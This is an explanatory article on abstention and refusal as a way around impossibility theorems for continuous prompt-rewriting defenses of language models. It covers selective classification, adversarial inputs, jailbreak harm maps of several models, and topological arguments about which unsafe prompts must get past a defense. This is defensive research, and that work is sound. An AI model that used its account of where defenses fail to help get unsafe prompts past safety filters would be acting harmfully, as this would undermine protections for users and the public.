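# Abstention and refusal as a way around robustness impossibility results

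## What do abstention, refusal and escalation mean, and when does abstaining pay?

An AI system abstains when it gives no answer to an input. The idea dates from the 1950s, when engineers wanted pattern-sorting machines to set doubtful cases aside instead of guessing. Chatbots now abstain for safety, declining requests that they could answer but should not. Abstention is also relevant to several theorems that no defense can keep an AI system both useful and safe on every input an attacker may choose. Many of these theorems assume that the system must always answer, or that its defense changes smoothly with the input.

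Suppose someone asks Claude Fable 5.1, a language model from Anthropic, a question about a virus. The model answers unless a separate program, a safety classifier, declines the request. In that case, the developer's software receives an ordinary response with a refusal marker and the name of the policy area, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. The developer can also arrange an automatic retry. In the example from Anthropic's *fable 5 fallback billing guide*, a request that the classifiers block on Claude Fable 5 goes to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. Users who switch off automatic retries can edit the message and try again, according to an Anthropic help page. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention in language models, describes defenses that automatically paraphrase a query before the model processes it.

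A system can respond to a request with an answer, a rewrite, a refusal or a transfer to another system. Refusal and transfer are both forms of abstention, and people often confuse them with other forms.

### Four ways of not answering

Abstention is the general term here, written ⊥ in formulas. Wen and colleagues use the word just as broadly. In their scheme, a system abstains fully if any one of three checks fails outright: whether the query has an answer, whether the model is confident in its response, and whether the query and response fit human values. This broad usage works, but it covers decisions made for quite different reasons.

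A system that abstains because it is uncertain withholds an answer that is too likely to be wrong. A model that refuses does so because policy counts the request as unsafe, however much the model knows. An outside filter usually blocks for policy reasons too, but the decision is made by a program separate from the model. Anthropic's billing guide distinguishes these blocks from the model's own refusals, although developers see the same marker for both. Escalation means then passing the case to a person or another system. The labels can overlap. If a filter blocks a request on one model and software then sends it to a second model, that is a refusal, a filter block and an escalation at once.

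*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) includes a question template that illustrates the difference between refusing because of a policy and abstaining because of uncertainty: "How can I find the phone number for [target]?" If the target is a real private person whose number the model has memorized, the model could answer correctly, so a rule based on uncertainty would let the answer through. Only a policy, applied by the model or a filter, stops it. If the target does not exist, the request is harmless and a safety filter has no reason to block it, but the model may invent a number. Only abstention from uncertainty prevents that. Escalation to a stronger model helps in neither case, since the first number should stay private and the second does not exist. It would help with a hard but harmless mathematics problem.

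Knowledge refusals and safety refusals can look alike, and Son and colleagues tested whether similar processes produce them. They built 213 sets of four matched prompts: one beyond the model's knowledge, one unsafe, and an answerable, harmless twin of each. In six models, they measured how internal activations shifted between a refused prompt and its twin. The two kinds of refusal shifted the activations in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they agreed most (1 would mean the same direction). But a simple classifier trained on safety refusals separated knowledge refusals from their twins with 80 to 86% accuracy, while one trained on knowledge refusals separated safety refusals from their twins with only 58 to 63% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. The researchers kept only prompts that all six models handled as intended, so these cases are clearer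 than those in ordinary use. Even so, it seems unwise to assume that training a model to admit ignorance also teaches it to recognize harm.

### Coverage, selective risk and Chow's rule

The mathematics of abstention starts from a *selective classifier*. This is a pair (h, S), where h is a predictor and S is the set of inputs on which the system answers:

output(x) = h(x) if x is in S, and ⊥ otherwise.

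Two numbers describe its performance when inputs x and their correct labels y come from some fixed distribution. *Coverage* is the share of inputs on which the system answers. *Selective risk* is the error rate among those inputs:

coverage = P(x ∈ S)

selective risk = P(h(x) ≠ y and x ∈ S) / P(x ∈ S)

If a system receives 1,000 inputs, answers 800 and gets 16 of those wrong, its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 2%. Neither number means much alone. For example, a system that answers only its easiest question may have a selective risk of zero but be of little use.

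How large should S be? That depends on what an abstention costs. Let a correct answer cost 0, an error cost 1 and an abstention cost c, and let p(x) be the probability that the system's best guess on x is right. Answering then has an expected cost of 1 − p(x), and abstaining costs c for certain. Answering is at least as cheap when 1 − p(x) ≤ c, which rearranges to

answer only when p(x) ≥ 1 − c.

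This is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow. At equality, answering and abstaining have the same expected loss, and textbooks differ on which to prefer.

With c = 0.2, the threshold is 0.8. A guess that is right with probability 0.9 has an expected loss of 0.1, less than the 0.2 for abstaining, so the system answers. At probability 0.7, the expected loss is 0.3, so it abstains. The decision depends only on which side of the threshold the probability lies. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, once the probability is known to exceed 0.8, learning whether it exceeds 0.88 or 0.96 does not change the decision.

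When c = 0, abstaining carries no penalty, the threshold is 1, and the system abstains whenever there is any doubt. Real problems nearly always leave some doubt, so a designer who sets c = 0 needs another way to keep the system answering. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) takes roughly this approach for scientific claims. It sets the abstention penalty to zero, ranks endorsing an unsupported claim as the worst error, and separately controls how much the system answers.

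With two classes and c = 0.5, the rule never calls for abstaining, because the more likely class always has a probability of at least 0.5, which meets the threshold. With k classes, the most likely class has a probability of at least 1/k, so abstaining is never better than guessing once c reaches 1 − 1/k, or 0.9 for ten classes. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) uses a version of the rule in which c can vary with the input x. This suits a medical system where failing to answer does more harm in an emergency than at a routine check-up.

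### From known probabilities to trained networks

Chow's papers of 1957 and 1970 are among the earliest on abstention. El-Yaniv and Wiener note in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (2010) that these papers covered the case where the probabilities are fully known. Real systems have only estimates of these probabilities, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that errors in the estimates can make Chow's rule suboptimal. It proposed a separate threshold for each class.

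El-Yaniv and Wiener asked which combinations of coverage and selective risk a learner can achieve from a finite set of labeled examples. Researchers now plot this trade-off as a risk-coverage curve. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) extended the approach to deep networks in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*. They doubted that anyone could sensibly set c, the penalty for abstaining, in cases such as an autopilot handing control back to the driver, so they dropped it and let the user choose a maximum error rate instead. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes the same aim in general terms, as answering as often as possible while keeping selective risk under a cap.

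Their method takes a trained network and a score that ranks its predictions by confidence, such as the network's highest class score. It sorts fresh labeled examples by that score and runs a binary search for a threshold, at each step computing an upper bound on the true error rate among examples above the threshold. The bound at the final threshold holds with high probability, 99.9% in their experiments. This guarantee holds even if the scores are not accurate probabilities, but a poor ranking can leave the result far from the target error rate.

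Geifman and El-Yaniv tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a network that was 93.54% accurate when it always answered. The first three columns below give their results. The costs follow from those results if each error counts as 1 and each abstention counts as c.

| Target error rate | Coverage | Selective risk | Cost per 100 images, c = 0.2 | Cost per 100 images, c = 0.5 |
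|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.92% | 5.0 | 11.4 |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.49% | 4.3 | 8.9 |
| 4% | 93.2% | 3.80% | 4.9 | 7.0 |
| 6% | 97.8% | 5.72% | 6.0 | 6.7 |
| None (always answers) | 100% | 6.46% | 6.5 | 6.5 |

At c = 0.2, all of these thresholds beat answering everything, and the 2% target does best. Lowering the target to 1% removes few further errors and gives up many correct answers. At c = 0.5, none of the thresholds beats answering everything. The network and its mistakes are the same in both columns, so whether abstaining is worthwhile here depends entirely on c, the penalty for abstaining.

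Escalation matters because it changes c, the loss from abstaining. If a competent person picks up the case quickly, c is small and the system should hand over often, but c may be large if the user is left without help. *Knowing When to Quit* (Davidov, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) builds this into a rule for language models that reason at length before answering. A correct final answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and abstaining earns a fixed reward that represents the value of the fallback, perhaps a human expert or a stronger model. The system abstains partway through its reasoning once its estimated chance of success falls below that reward. This is Chow's threshold with the reward equal to 1 − c, except that the system applies it repeatedly as the text grows.

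Abstaining can greatly improve accuracy on hard problems, but it can also leave most of them unanswered. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition mathematics problems, the small model Phi-3 was right 16% of the time when it always answered. When it abstained on 90% of problems, 64% of its answers were right, compared with 34% for the baseline methods.

### When an attacker picks the input

All these figures are averages over inputs that nobody chose with bad intent. An *adversarial input* is one that somebody chose or altered to make the system fail. *Playing it Safe* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) gives the example of stickers on a stop sign that make a vision system classify the sign as a speed limit sign.

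Average error is a poor guide to performance on such inputs. A classifier with a selective risk of 1% is wrong on one in a hundred of the ordinary inputs it answers. But an attacker can search for an input that the classifier answers wrongly and submit it repeatedly, and a deterministic system will fail every time. This would not violate Geifman and El-Yaniv's guarantee, which covers only inputs from the same distribution as the labeled examples. Heinzler (2025), in *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings*, notes that once an adversary can insert inputs into a stream of data, a system learning from that stream can no longer assume any distribution for what it receives. A confidence threshold alone does not solve this, because an attacker who knows about it will look for an input on which the system is both wrong and confident.

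Laidlaw and Feizi therefore count errors in two ways. *Natural error* is the share of clean inputs, those no attacker has touched, on which the system either answers wrongly or abstains. *Adversarial error* is the share of clean inputs that an attacker can turn into a wrong answer by moving them no further than a distance ε:

adversarial error = P(some x′ within ε of x gives an output that is neither y nor ⊥)

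Abstaining on the altered input counts as a success, on the reasoning that a self-driving car unsure about an object can stop or ask a human to take over without knowing what the object is. Abstaining on a clean input counts as an error, so a system that always abstains has an adversarial error of zero and a natural error of 100%. Heinzler's learner is likewise penalized for abstaining only on inputs that were not inserted. This scoring suits a car that can pull over safely, but it suits a public service much less, because an attacker may want to cause exactly those abstentions.

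### What it means to escape a theorem

An impossibility theorem has the form "no system with properties A and B can achieve G". Escaping it means building a system that lacks A or B, so that the theorem is still true but doesn't apply to that system.

Learning without errors is one example. A learner that must always answer cannot in general guarantee a classifier that never errs from a finite sample, because several rules may fit the sample and still disagree elsewhere. Wiener and El-Yaniv (2015), in *Agnostic Pointwise-Competitive Selective Classification*, write that classical results rule out guarantees of this type in the standard model, but that they become possible "when changing the rules of the game", which here means allowing the learner to abstain. For labels without noise, their earlier paper gives the strategy of keeping every candidate rule that fits the training data and answering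 only where all of them agree.

Suppose the true rule labels numbers negative below some cutoff and positive from the cutoff up. The training data show 3 as negative and 5 as positive, with nothing in between, so every cutoff above 3 and up to 5 fits. The system answers "negative" up to 3 and "positive" from 5, where all these cutoffs agree, and abstains in the gap. As long as the true cutoff is one of them, every answer is correct, even on inputs an attacker has picked, because the distribution of test inputs affects coverage but not correctness.

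El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that with finitely many candidate rules, the share of inputs rejected shrinks in proportion to 1/m as the number m of training examples grows, so a learner with enough data rejects few inputs. With infinitely many candidates, abstention can be useless. For linear classifiers, which separate two classes by a straight line or its higher-dimensional equivalent, they constructed a distribution on which any learner that guarantees zero error must reject every input.

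## What does the impossibility theorem for continuous defenses prove?

A pure rewriter is a defense that can change a prompt but never abstains, so the model always receives some prompt and answers it. For example, it might paraphrase every prompt so that a carefully worded attack loses its effect. In *The Defense Trilemma* (April 2026), Manish Bhatt and colleagues proved that no pure rewriter can make every response safe if it also leaves safe prompts alone and never treats two similar prompts very differently. The proof is short and correct, but its importance for real systems depends on what counts as similar and on what happens exactly at the line between safe and unsafe.

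### The theorem and its proof

Let X be the set of prompts. The defense map D turns each prompt x into a prompt D(x), and the model answers D(x) instead of x. The harm score f(x) measures how harmful the model's response to x is, and x is safe if f(x) is below a threshold τ. A designer might want D to have three properties:

- Continuity: D sends nearby prompts to nearby prompts, with no jumps.
- Utility preservation: D leaves every safe prompt as it is, so D(x) = x whenever f(x) < τ.
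- Completeness: every prompt is safe after rewriting, so f(D(x)) < τ for every x in X.

No D has all three, provided that X is connected, f is continuous, and at least one prompt scores below τ and at least one above it. A space is connected if it is all in one piece, like a line segment or a disc but unlike two islands. (X must also be a Hausdorff space, a technical condition that any space with an ordinary notion of distance meets.)

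In the simplest case, X is the set of numbers from 0 to 1, with f(x) = x and τ = 0.5. Each number stands for a prompt, and larger numbers are more harmful. Utility preservation requires D to leave every number below 0.5 unchanged, so D(0.4) = 0.4, D(0.49) = 0.49, and D(0.499) = 0.499. As the inputs approach 0.5, so do the outputs, and because D is continuous, D(0.5) = 0.5. The harm score after rewriting is therefore 0.5, which is not below τ, so D is incomplete whatever it does to the numbers above 0.5.

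The general proof takes the same route. It needs two definitions. A set is *closed* if it contains every point that its members close in on, and *open* if every member has some room around it that also lies in the set. The numbers from 0 up to but not including 0.5 are open within X but not closed, because they close in on 0.5 and leave it out. In outline, following *T1 · Boundary Fixation*, a page on the project's website, the steps are:

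1. The prompts that D leaves unchanged form a closed set. If unchanged prompts close in on some prompt x, then by continuity their rewrites close in on D(x). But those rewrites are the prompts themselves, which close in on x, so D(x) = x.
2. D leaves every safe prompt unchanged. By step 1, it also leaves unchanged every prompt that safe prompts close in on.
3. The safe region is open. If f(x) is below τ, a small enough move keeps it below τ, because f is continuous.
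4. The safe region is neither empty nor the whole of X, and in a connected space no such set is both open and closed. So the safe region is not closed, and safe prompts close in on some prompt z that is not safe itself.
5. The score f(z) cannot exceed τ, because scores below τ close in on it, and it cannot be less than τ, because z is not safe. So f(z) = τ. By step 2, D(z) = z, and z reaches the model unchanged with a score of exactly τ.

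Bhatt and colleagues checked the whole theory, about 360 theorems, with the proof checker Lean. This confirms that the theorems follow from their assumptions, but not whether language models and their defenses satisfy those assumptions.

### What happens without each assumption

Each assumption is necessary. If prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1 and those below 0.5 are safe, a defense can leave the safe prompts alone and send all the others to 0. Every output is then safe and no safe prompt changes, but D jumps at 0.5. A defense that sends every prompt to one fixed safe prompt is continuous and complete, but it makes the system useless. If only two prompts exist, one safe and one unsafe, sending both to the safe one achieves all three properties, because X is no longer connected.

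Some common defenses fall outside the theorem. *Limitations & Counter-examples*, another page from the same project, lists safety training of the model, output filters, keyword blocklists, human review and systems that can reject a prompt instead of rewriting it.

No paraphraser leaves safe prompts exactly as they were, but a similar result holds under weaker forms of utility preservation. Suppose that D rewords safe prompts freely but keeps their harm scores the same. The argument above then applies to scores instead of prompts, so for some z with f(z) = τ, D's output also has a score of τ. If D may change the score of a safe prompt by up to 0.05, its output for some threshold prompt still has a score of at least τ − 0.05. A designer who wants D to bring every threshold prompt below τ by some margin therefore has to accept changes of at least that size to the scores of some safe prompts.

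### Prompts near the threshold

The basic theorem guarantees only that at least one prompt z exists. Bhatt and colleagues also proved two results about the prompts around z, assuming limits on how fast f and D can change. If f has Lipschitz constant L and D has Lipschitz constant K, moving a prompt by a distance r changes its harm score by at most Lr and moves its rewrite by at most Kr.

Take a prompt x near z. Since D(z) = z, the rewrite D(x) lies within K·dist(x, z) of z. The harm score changes by at most L times that distance, and it equals τ at z, so

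f(D(x)) ≥ τ − LK·dist(x, z).

With τ = 0.5, L = 2 and K = 1, a prompt at a distance of 0.05 from z has a score of at least 0.4 after the defense is applied. The defense may still make the prompt safe, but it can bring the score at most 0.1 below τ. This limit matters mainly to a designer who wants scores well below the threshold.

The other result does leave prompts strictly unsafe, under a further condition. It uses a constant ℓ, which limits how fast the harm score changes between a prompt and its own rewrite:

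|f(D(x)) − f(x)| ≤ ℓ·dist(x, D(x)).

The constant ℓ is never larger than L, and it is much smaller if D moves prompts in directions where harm changes slowly. The distance from x to D(x) is at most the distance from x to z plus the distance from z to D(x), and this sum is at most (K + 1)·dist(x, z). The defense can therefore lower the score of x by at most ℓ(K + 1)·dist(x, z). If the score of x exceeds τ by more than that, D(x) is still unsafe.

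Such prompts exist whenever harm rises steeply enough at z, specifically when G > ℓ(K + 1), where G is the slope of f at z in the steepest direction. A region of prompts with positive volume then stays above τ. With G = 5, ℓ = 1 and K = 1, a prompt 0.05 from z in the steepest direction scores about τ + 0.25. The defense can lower that score by at most 0.1, which leaves at least about τ + 0.15.

No defense can meet this condition if ℓ equals L, because G cannot exceed L. A defense that moves prompts in the direction where harm falls fastest tends to have a large ℓ, and then the result does not guarantee failure. The result applies most easily to defenses that move prompts along lines of nearly equal harm, and it is not very surprising that those defenses leave unsafe prompts unsafe.

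Bhatt and colleagues roughly estimate that G = 5, ℓ = 1 and K = 1 for Llama-3-8B with a hypothetical defense that moves each unsafe prompt to the nearest safe one. These values cannot all be right, because they imply that a strictly unsafe region remains, whereas such a defense would bring every score down to τ or lower and leave no such region.

### Finite, multi-turn and randomized versions

Real prompts are finite strings of symbols, and a system with a length limit can receive only finitely many of them. Bhatt and colleagues therefore proved a version that doesn't require continuity. Suppose that D is complete and utility-preserving on a finite set, and let u be an unsafe prompt. Then D(u) is safe, so D leaves it unchanged, which means that D(D(u)) = D(u). Since u is unsafe and D(u) is safe, they are different prompts, yet D maps both to D(u). A complete, utility-preserving defense must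 therefore merge distinct inputs. A utility-preserving defense that never merges inputs leaves every unsafe prompt unsafe.

This is a much weaker obstacle than the continuous theorem. A defense that replaces every unsafe prompt with "Tell me about the weather" merges many inputs, which is fine for safety. The merging does affect monitoring, because the model receives the same text whether the user asked about the weather or attempted an attack. Any program that logs or counts attacks therefore has to run before D does.

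The continuous theorem applies separately to each turn of a conversation. If safe and unsafe prompts exist at turn t, and the defense at that turn is continuous and utility-preserving, then the defense leaves some threshold prompt unchanged. This holds even when the harm scores and the defense depend on everything said earlier, so giving a defense memory does not avoid the problem. The result does not show that the failures grow worse as the conversation continues.

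Choosing D's rewrite at random does not help either if the average harm score after rewriting, g(x), is continuous. If g also equals f on safe prompts, some z has f(z) = g(z) = τ. Either every rewrite of z scores exactly τ, or some score above it. For example, if τ = 0.5, a rewriter might turn z into a prompt scoring 0.4 half the time and 0.6 the other half, so half the responses are unsafe. A defense can escape this result if its probability of blocking a prompt jumps at some point, because g then need not be continuous.

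### Tests on language models

To test the theory, Bhatt and colleagues used a harm score and a square map of prompts from *Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). One axis of the map measures how indirectly a prompt asks for something, and the other measures how much authority it claims. Munshi and colleagues divided the map into 25 × 25 cells, then ran a search that repeatedly altered prompts and stored the most harmful one it found for each cell. Two language models judged every response in ten categories of harm, and the harm score is the highest category score, between 0 and 1.

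The maps differ greatly between models. On Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, the search filled 394 cells, and 370 of them scored above 0.5. On OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini, no prompt scored above 0.5. With τ = 0.5, that model has no unsafe prompts on the map, so the theorem does not apply to it.

Bhatt and colleagues then made new maps of two OpenAI models. For each model, they compared the cells that had to stay unsafe according to the steepness result with the cells that stayed unsafe after the defense.

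| Model | τ | Cells filled | Defense | Had to stay unsafe | Stayed unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 0.30 | 14 | None: D(x) = x | 7 | 7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, short run | 0.50 | 9 | None: D(x) = x | 7 | 7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, long run | 0.50 | 82 | None: D(x) = x | 66 | 66 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, long run, smoothed scores | 0.50 | 82 | Sideways moves | 3 | 68 |

The perfect matches in the first three rows carry no information, because they would occur for any model and any scores. A defense that does nothing has ℓ = 0, so the formula for the cells that had to stay unsafe reduces to "all cells that score above τ". Those are, by definition, the cells that stay unsafe when no defense is in place.

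The fourth row is a real comparison. Bhatt and colleagues fitted a smooth surface to the 82 scores and built a defense to satisfy the theorem's steepness condition, though nobody would deploy it. The defense moves each cell almost exactly along the lines of equal harm, at 89.5 degrees to the direction in which harm falls fastest. This kept ℓ down to 0.86 and ℓ(K + 1) to 1.77, against a slope G of 23.6. All 3 cells that the theory predicted would stay unsafe did, and so did 65 others. Those 65 don't contradict the theorem, which guarantees only that certain prompts stay unsafe, but they show that it accounts for little of the failure, even with a defense designed to meet its condition.

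This test also probably did not meet the theorem's conditions. The defense moved all 82 cells, although only 66 had scored above the threshold before smoothing. A utility-preserving defense would have left the 16 safe cells unchanged.

A test like this could show whether real models and defenses satisfy the theorem's assumptions, but it cannot confirm the theorem, which already has a proof. One detail of the long run counts against the assumptions. Among the cells on the boundary between safe and unsafe, the score closest to the threshold was still 0.375 away from it. The steepest slope on the map was 23.63, and neighboring cells are about 0.04 apart, so at that slope the score crosses almost its whole range from one cell to the next. At this resolution, the harm score looks more like a sudden jump than a gradual rise. A finer grid might reveal a gradual rise or an even steeper jump.

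Munshi and colleagues had tested more realistic defenses on Llama-3-8B: a filter for improbable text, a paraphraser and a "constitutional" rewriter. They reported no violations of a bound much like the near-threshold one above, except that it uses the distance from x to the nearest safe prompt. But their estimates of the constants were large, with L at 6.75 and K between 13 and 23. For a prompt one cell away from the nearest safe one, even the smallest K gives

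0.5 − 6.75 × 13.14 × 0.04 ≈ −3.0.

Harm scores cannot be negative, so no defense whatsoever could have violated the bound at that distance.

The other evidence from this experiment gives only mixed support to the claim that such defenses cannot remove unsafe regions. The constitutional rewriter cut the number of unsafe cells from 370 to about 107, mainly because the search filled only 18.7% of the map instead of 63.0%. Of the cells it did fill, 91.5% were still unsafe, against 93.9% without a defense. Of the cells that had been unsafe, 27.3% remained so under this defense, compared with 70.0% under the paraphraser and 76.5% under the filter. Some prompts with the maximum score got past all three defenses, so none was complete. These results do not establish whether continuity was the cause. A filter that blocks text above some cutoff is discontinuous at the cutoff, and a finite estimate of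 K does not show that a defense is continuous, because every rule has a finite K on a finite set of separate points.

### Are prompts connected?

The theorem's first assumption is the furthest from practice, because prompts are discrete. No prompt lies halfway between "cat" and "car". If distance is the number of edits, any two different prompts are at least one edit apart, so every defense is continuous in the mathematical sense, even a blocklist. The space is also not connected, so the counterexample with two prompts works on a larger scale. A defense can send each unsafe prompt to a safe one and leave the rest unchanged.

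Munshi and colleagues acknowledge that prompts are discrete. They describe their objects as continuous only after a "lift", which assigns each prompt a position on the map or a list of numbers from a sentence encoder, a program that places texts with similar meanings close together. This gives a more useful notion of distance than counting edits, but it does not make the space connected. The possible prompts can be listed one after another, and a set of more than one point that can be listed this way is never connected, however densely the points are packed. To apply the theorem, someone must fill the gaps with positions that correspond to no prompt.

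Bhatt and colleagues do this with the Tietze extension theorem, a standard result. Given any finite set of prompts with measured scores, at least one safe and one unsafe, there is a continuous harm score on the whole space that agrees with all the measurements. The impossibility then holds for every continuous defense on that space, but the prompt z that gets past the defense may lie in one of the gaps, where no user can send it. Also, each cell of the map holds the most harmful prompt found there, so its score may differ from that of the prompt a defense sends to that cell.

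There is some reason to take the gaps between prompts seriously, because a language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector of real numbers and then performs largely smooth calculations on these vectors. *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (Marro, Evangelista and colleagues, 2025) argues that models including Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral learn to represent sentences as functions on a continuous input space. An attacker who could feed vectors directly into an open model could use points between prompts.

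Text typed by a user, though, is not a continuous input. *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) defines a transformer, the standard design for language models, as a function from finite sequences of tokens to probabilities for the next token. The calculation in between may be continuous. But that would not guarantee that D is continuous, because D is a separate program. A rewriter outputs text, so it must choose one word over another, and a tiny change in the prompt can change that choice.

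The theorem is best understood as a constraint on defenses that behave smoothly at the scale where prompts differ in meaning. Most designers probably want to treat similar requests similarly, at least to some extent, and the proof shows where that goal conflicts with a sharp limit on harm.

### Is a score of exactly τ harmful?

Even on a connected space, the basic theorem guarantees only that at least one prompt has a score of exactly τ. Whether that matters depends on the response at the threshold. If it is a polite refusal that gives slightly too much information, it is harmless. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge this and advise designers to choose τ so that behavior at the threshold is benign.

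The theorem in fact depends on the strict inequality in its definition of safety. Return to the line from 0 to 1, with f(x) = x and τ = 0.5, and consider the defense

D(x) = min(x, 0.5).

The defense leaves every number up to 0.5 unchanged and maps every larger number to 0.5. It is continuous, it preserves every safe prompt, and no output scores above 0.5. If a score of exactly 0.5 counts as safe, then every output is safe. If it counts as unsafe, the defense fails on every number from 0.5 upward, though each of those outputs has the lowest possible unsafe score.

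A designer can keep outputs off the threshold by leaving a margin. If real harm starts at 0.5, the defense D(x) = min(x, 0.4) keeps every output at 0.4 or below, but it also alters the harmless prompts between 0.4 and 0.5. When prompts lie on a line, as they do here, the impossibility amounts to little more than a choice between a strict and a non-strict inequality, or a modest loss of utility.

### Unsafe prompts with safe prompts all around

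On the line, the unsafe prompts lay at one end, so the defense could push them all back toward the safe side. A different layout makes this impossible. The argument below is original reasoning, not a result of Bhatt and colleagues, and only the topological theorems it uses come from the literature.

Suppose first that the unsafe prompts lie between 0.4 and 0.6, with the most harmful one at 0.5. A utility-preserving D leaves everything below 0.4 and above 0.6 unchanged, so D(0.3) = 0.3 and D(0.7) = 0.7. If D is continuous, it must also take every value in between. It therefore maps some prompt to 0.5, the most harmful prompt, and treating the threshold as safe no longer helps.

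The corresponding case in the plane is an unsafe disc surrounded by safe prompts. Let |x| be the distance of x from the center, and let the harm score be f(x) = 1 − |x| up to a distance of 1 and 0 beyond. With τ = 0.5, the prompts closer than 0.5 to the center are unsafe, and the center has the maximum score of 1. Could a continuous D move all the unsafe prompts to the disc's rim?

A *retraction* of a space onto part of itself is a continuous map that sends everything into that part and leaves every point of that part where it is. The no-retraction theorem, associated with the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, states that no retraction of a disc onto its boundary circle exists. The lecture notes *Retractions and Fixed Points* derive it from basic topology. Intuitively, one cannot push a drumhead out to its rim without tearing it.

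Suppose that some continuous, utility-preserving D never outputs the center. The disc of radius 1 has a boundary circle consisting entirely of safe prompts. Applying D to each point of this disc, then sliding the result along a straight ray from the center until it lands on the circle, gives a map from the disc to the circle. This map is continuous because D is continuous and sliding is continuous everywhere except at the center, where no direction is defined and which D never outputs. The map also leaves every point on the circle fixed, because D doesn't change safe prompts and a point already on the circle doesn't need to slide. It is therefore a retraction of the disc onto its boundary circle. No such retraction exists, so D must output the center for some input.

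That input must be unsafe, because D leaves every safe prompt unchanged. An attacker who finds it gets the most harmful response in the space, with a score of 1 instead of 0.5. Sliding from any other unsafe point instead of the center gives the same contradiction, so every unsafe prompt is D's rewrite of some unsafe prompt.

Adding a margin does not help. Even if D may alter every prompt that scores 0.2 or more, it still leaves the circle of radius 1 unchanged, because the score there is 0, and the proof needs only that. Allowing small changes to safe prompts does not help either. If D moves each point of that circle by less than 1, the straight segment from the point to its rewrite misses the center. One can then slide the rewrites back to their starting points without crossing the center, so the topology in *Retractions and Fixed Points* again rules out a D that avoids the center.

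The same holds in higher dimensions, with a sphere of safe prompts in place of the circle. Bloch notes in *A Simple Proof of a Generalized No Retraction Theorem* (2009) that exact analogs of the classical theorem hold there. The unsafe region can have any shape, as long as such a sphere encloses it.

The maps by Munshi and colleagues do not settle whether real models have unsafe regions like this. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the plots show bullseye patterns around some harmful spots, but many of the harmful cells lie along the top edge of the map, where nothing surrounds them. On Llama-3-8B, narrow channels of lower harm cross the map at certain levels of claimed authority. If two such channels are safe and the band between them is unsafe all the way across, the argument for the line applies, so a path of prompts from one channel to the other must still cross the band after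 the defense rewrites the prompts. However, both maps reduce the prompts to two axes, and a region that looks enclosed on the map may be open in another direction.

The argument also leaves open how many prompts stay unsafe, which depends on K, the Lipschitz constant of D. Let x₀ be a prompt that D sends to the center. D sends every prompt within 0.5/K of x₀ to a point less than 0.5 from the center, so all of these prompts stay unsafe. This bound can't be improved in general, because a defense can stretch a small disc of radius 0.5/K around the center to cover the whole unsafe region and push all the other unsafe prompts out to the rim, where they score exactly τ. With K = 500, the prompts that stay strictly unsafe fill 1/250,000 of the original unsafe area. In 100 dimensions, K = 2 is enough to bring the share below one part in 10³⁰. Random testing would almost never find a region this small,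 but an attacker who knows this D can aim for the center.

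## Does a refusal option escape the continuous-defense theorem?

Yes, but only if the system can switch abruptly between answering and refusing. If every prompt's harm score is known, such a system can refuse exactly the prompts that score τ or more, so it answers every safe prompt and no unsafe one. A system that has to switch gradually must also refuse some safe prompts. A system that can only estimate harm scores needs a margin for error, and its designer may be unable to tell how large that margin should be.

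Bhatt and colleagues excluded refusal from their theorem instead of analyzing it, so the derivations below are original except where a source is cited. From here on, "unsafe" includes prompts that score exactly τ, because those count as failures in the theorem.

### Refusal as a separate outcome

Suppose a continuous defense D sends each prompt either to a prompt or to ⊥, and ⊥ is an isolated point. If D refuses a prompt x, it must send every prompt close enough to x to a point near ⊥. The only such point is ⊥ itself, so D refuses those prompts too. Likewise, if D lets x through, it lets through every prompt close enough to x. The refused prompts and the remaining prompts therefore form two disjoint open sets that cover the whole space. If the space is connected, one of these sets must be empty, so D refuses either every prompt or none.

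So a continuous D refuses either every prompt or none. If it refuses every prompt, the system is useless. If it refuses none, it is a pure rewriter, and the theorem applies. A useful refusal rule has to be discontinuous, and the simplest one is a hard cutoff:

D(x) = x if f(x) < τ, and ⊥ otherwise.

With f(x) = x and τ = 0.5, the system answers a prompt at 0.499 and refuses one at 0.5. It passes every safe prompt to the model unchanged and blocks every unsafe one. The rule works equally well if ⊥ means handing the case to a person.

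Bhatt and colleagues do not dispute this. According to *Limitations & Counter-examples*, discontinuous defenses "can be complete". The project's overview of *The Defense Trilemma* describes what remains after dropping continuity as "a hard rejecter at the boundary".

A rewriter can make the same jump by replacing every unsafe prompt with one fixed safe prompt, so refusal isn't strictly necessary, but it has practical advantages. A refusal tells users that they have no answer, whereas silently replacing their prompt gives them an answer to a question they never asked. A refusal also doesn't involve the model, so it doesn't depend on the model responding safely to the substitute prompt.

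### Can a real defense jump?

*Formal Framework*, another page from the same project, argues that continuity is a mild requirement and that production systems are effectively continuous. One of its examples is a learned classifier that outputs a continuous score. But a system that blocks every prompt scoring 0.5 or higher is still discontinuous, because it switches abruptly from allowing to blocking even if the score rises smoothly from 0.49 to 0.51 as the prompt changes.

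A deeper objection comes from physics. Lamport (1984) argued in *Buridan's Principle* that no device can make a discrete decision within a bounded time if its input varies continuously. The name comes from a donkey that starves halfway between two bales of hay. In a modern example, a driver at a railroad crossing must either cross before the train arrives or wait. Because physical motion is continuous, some arrival time for the car between "early enough to cross" and "late enough to wait" leaves it on the track. Lamport points out that stopping whenever the decision is unclear does not help, because the driver must then decide whether it is unclear, which is the same problem again. Random noise can stop anyone from causing the failure on purpose, but it can still happen by accident.

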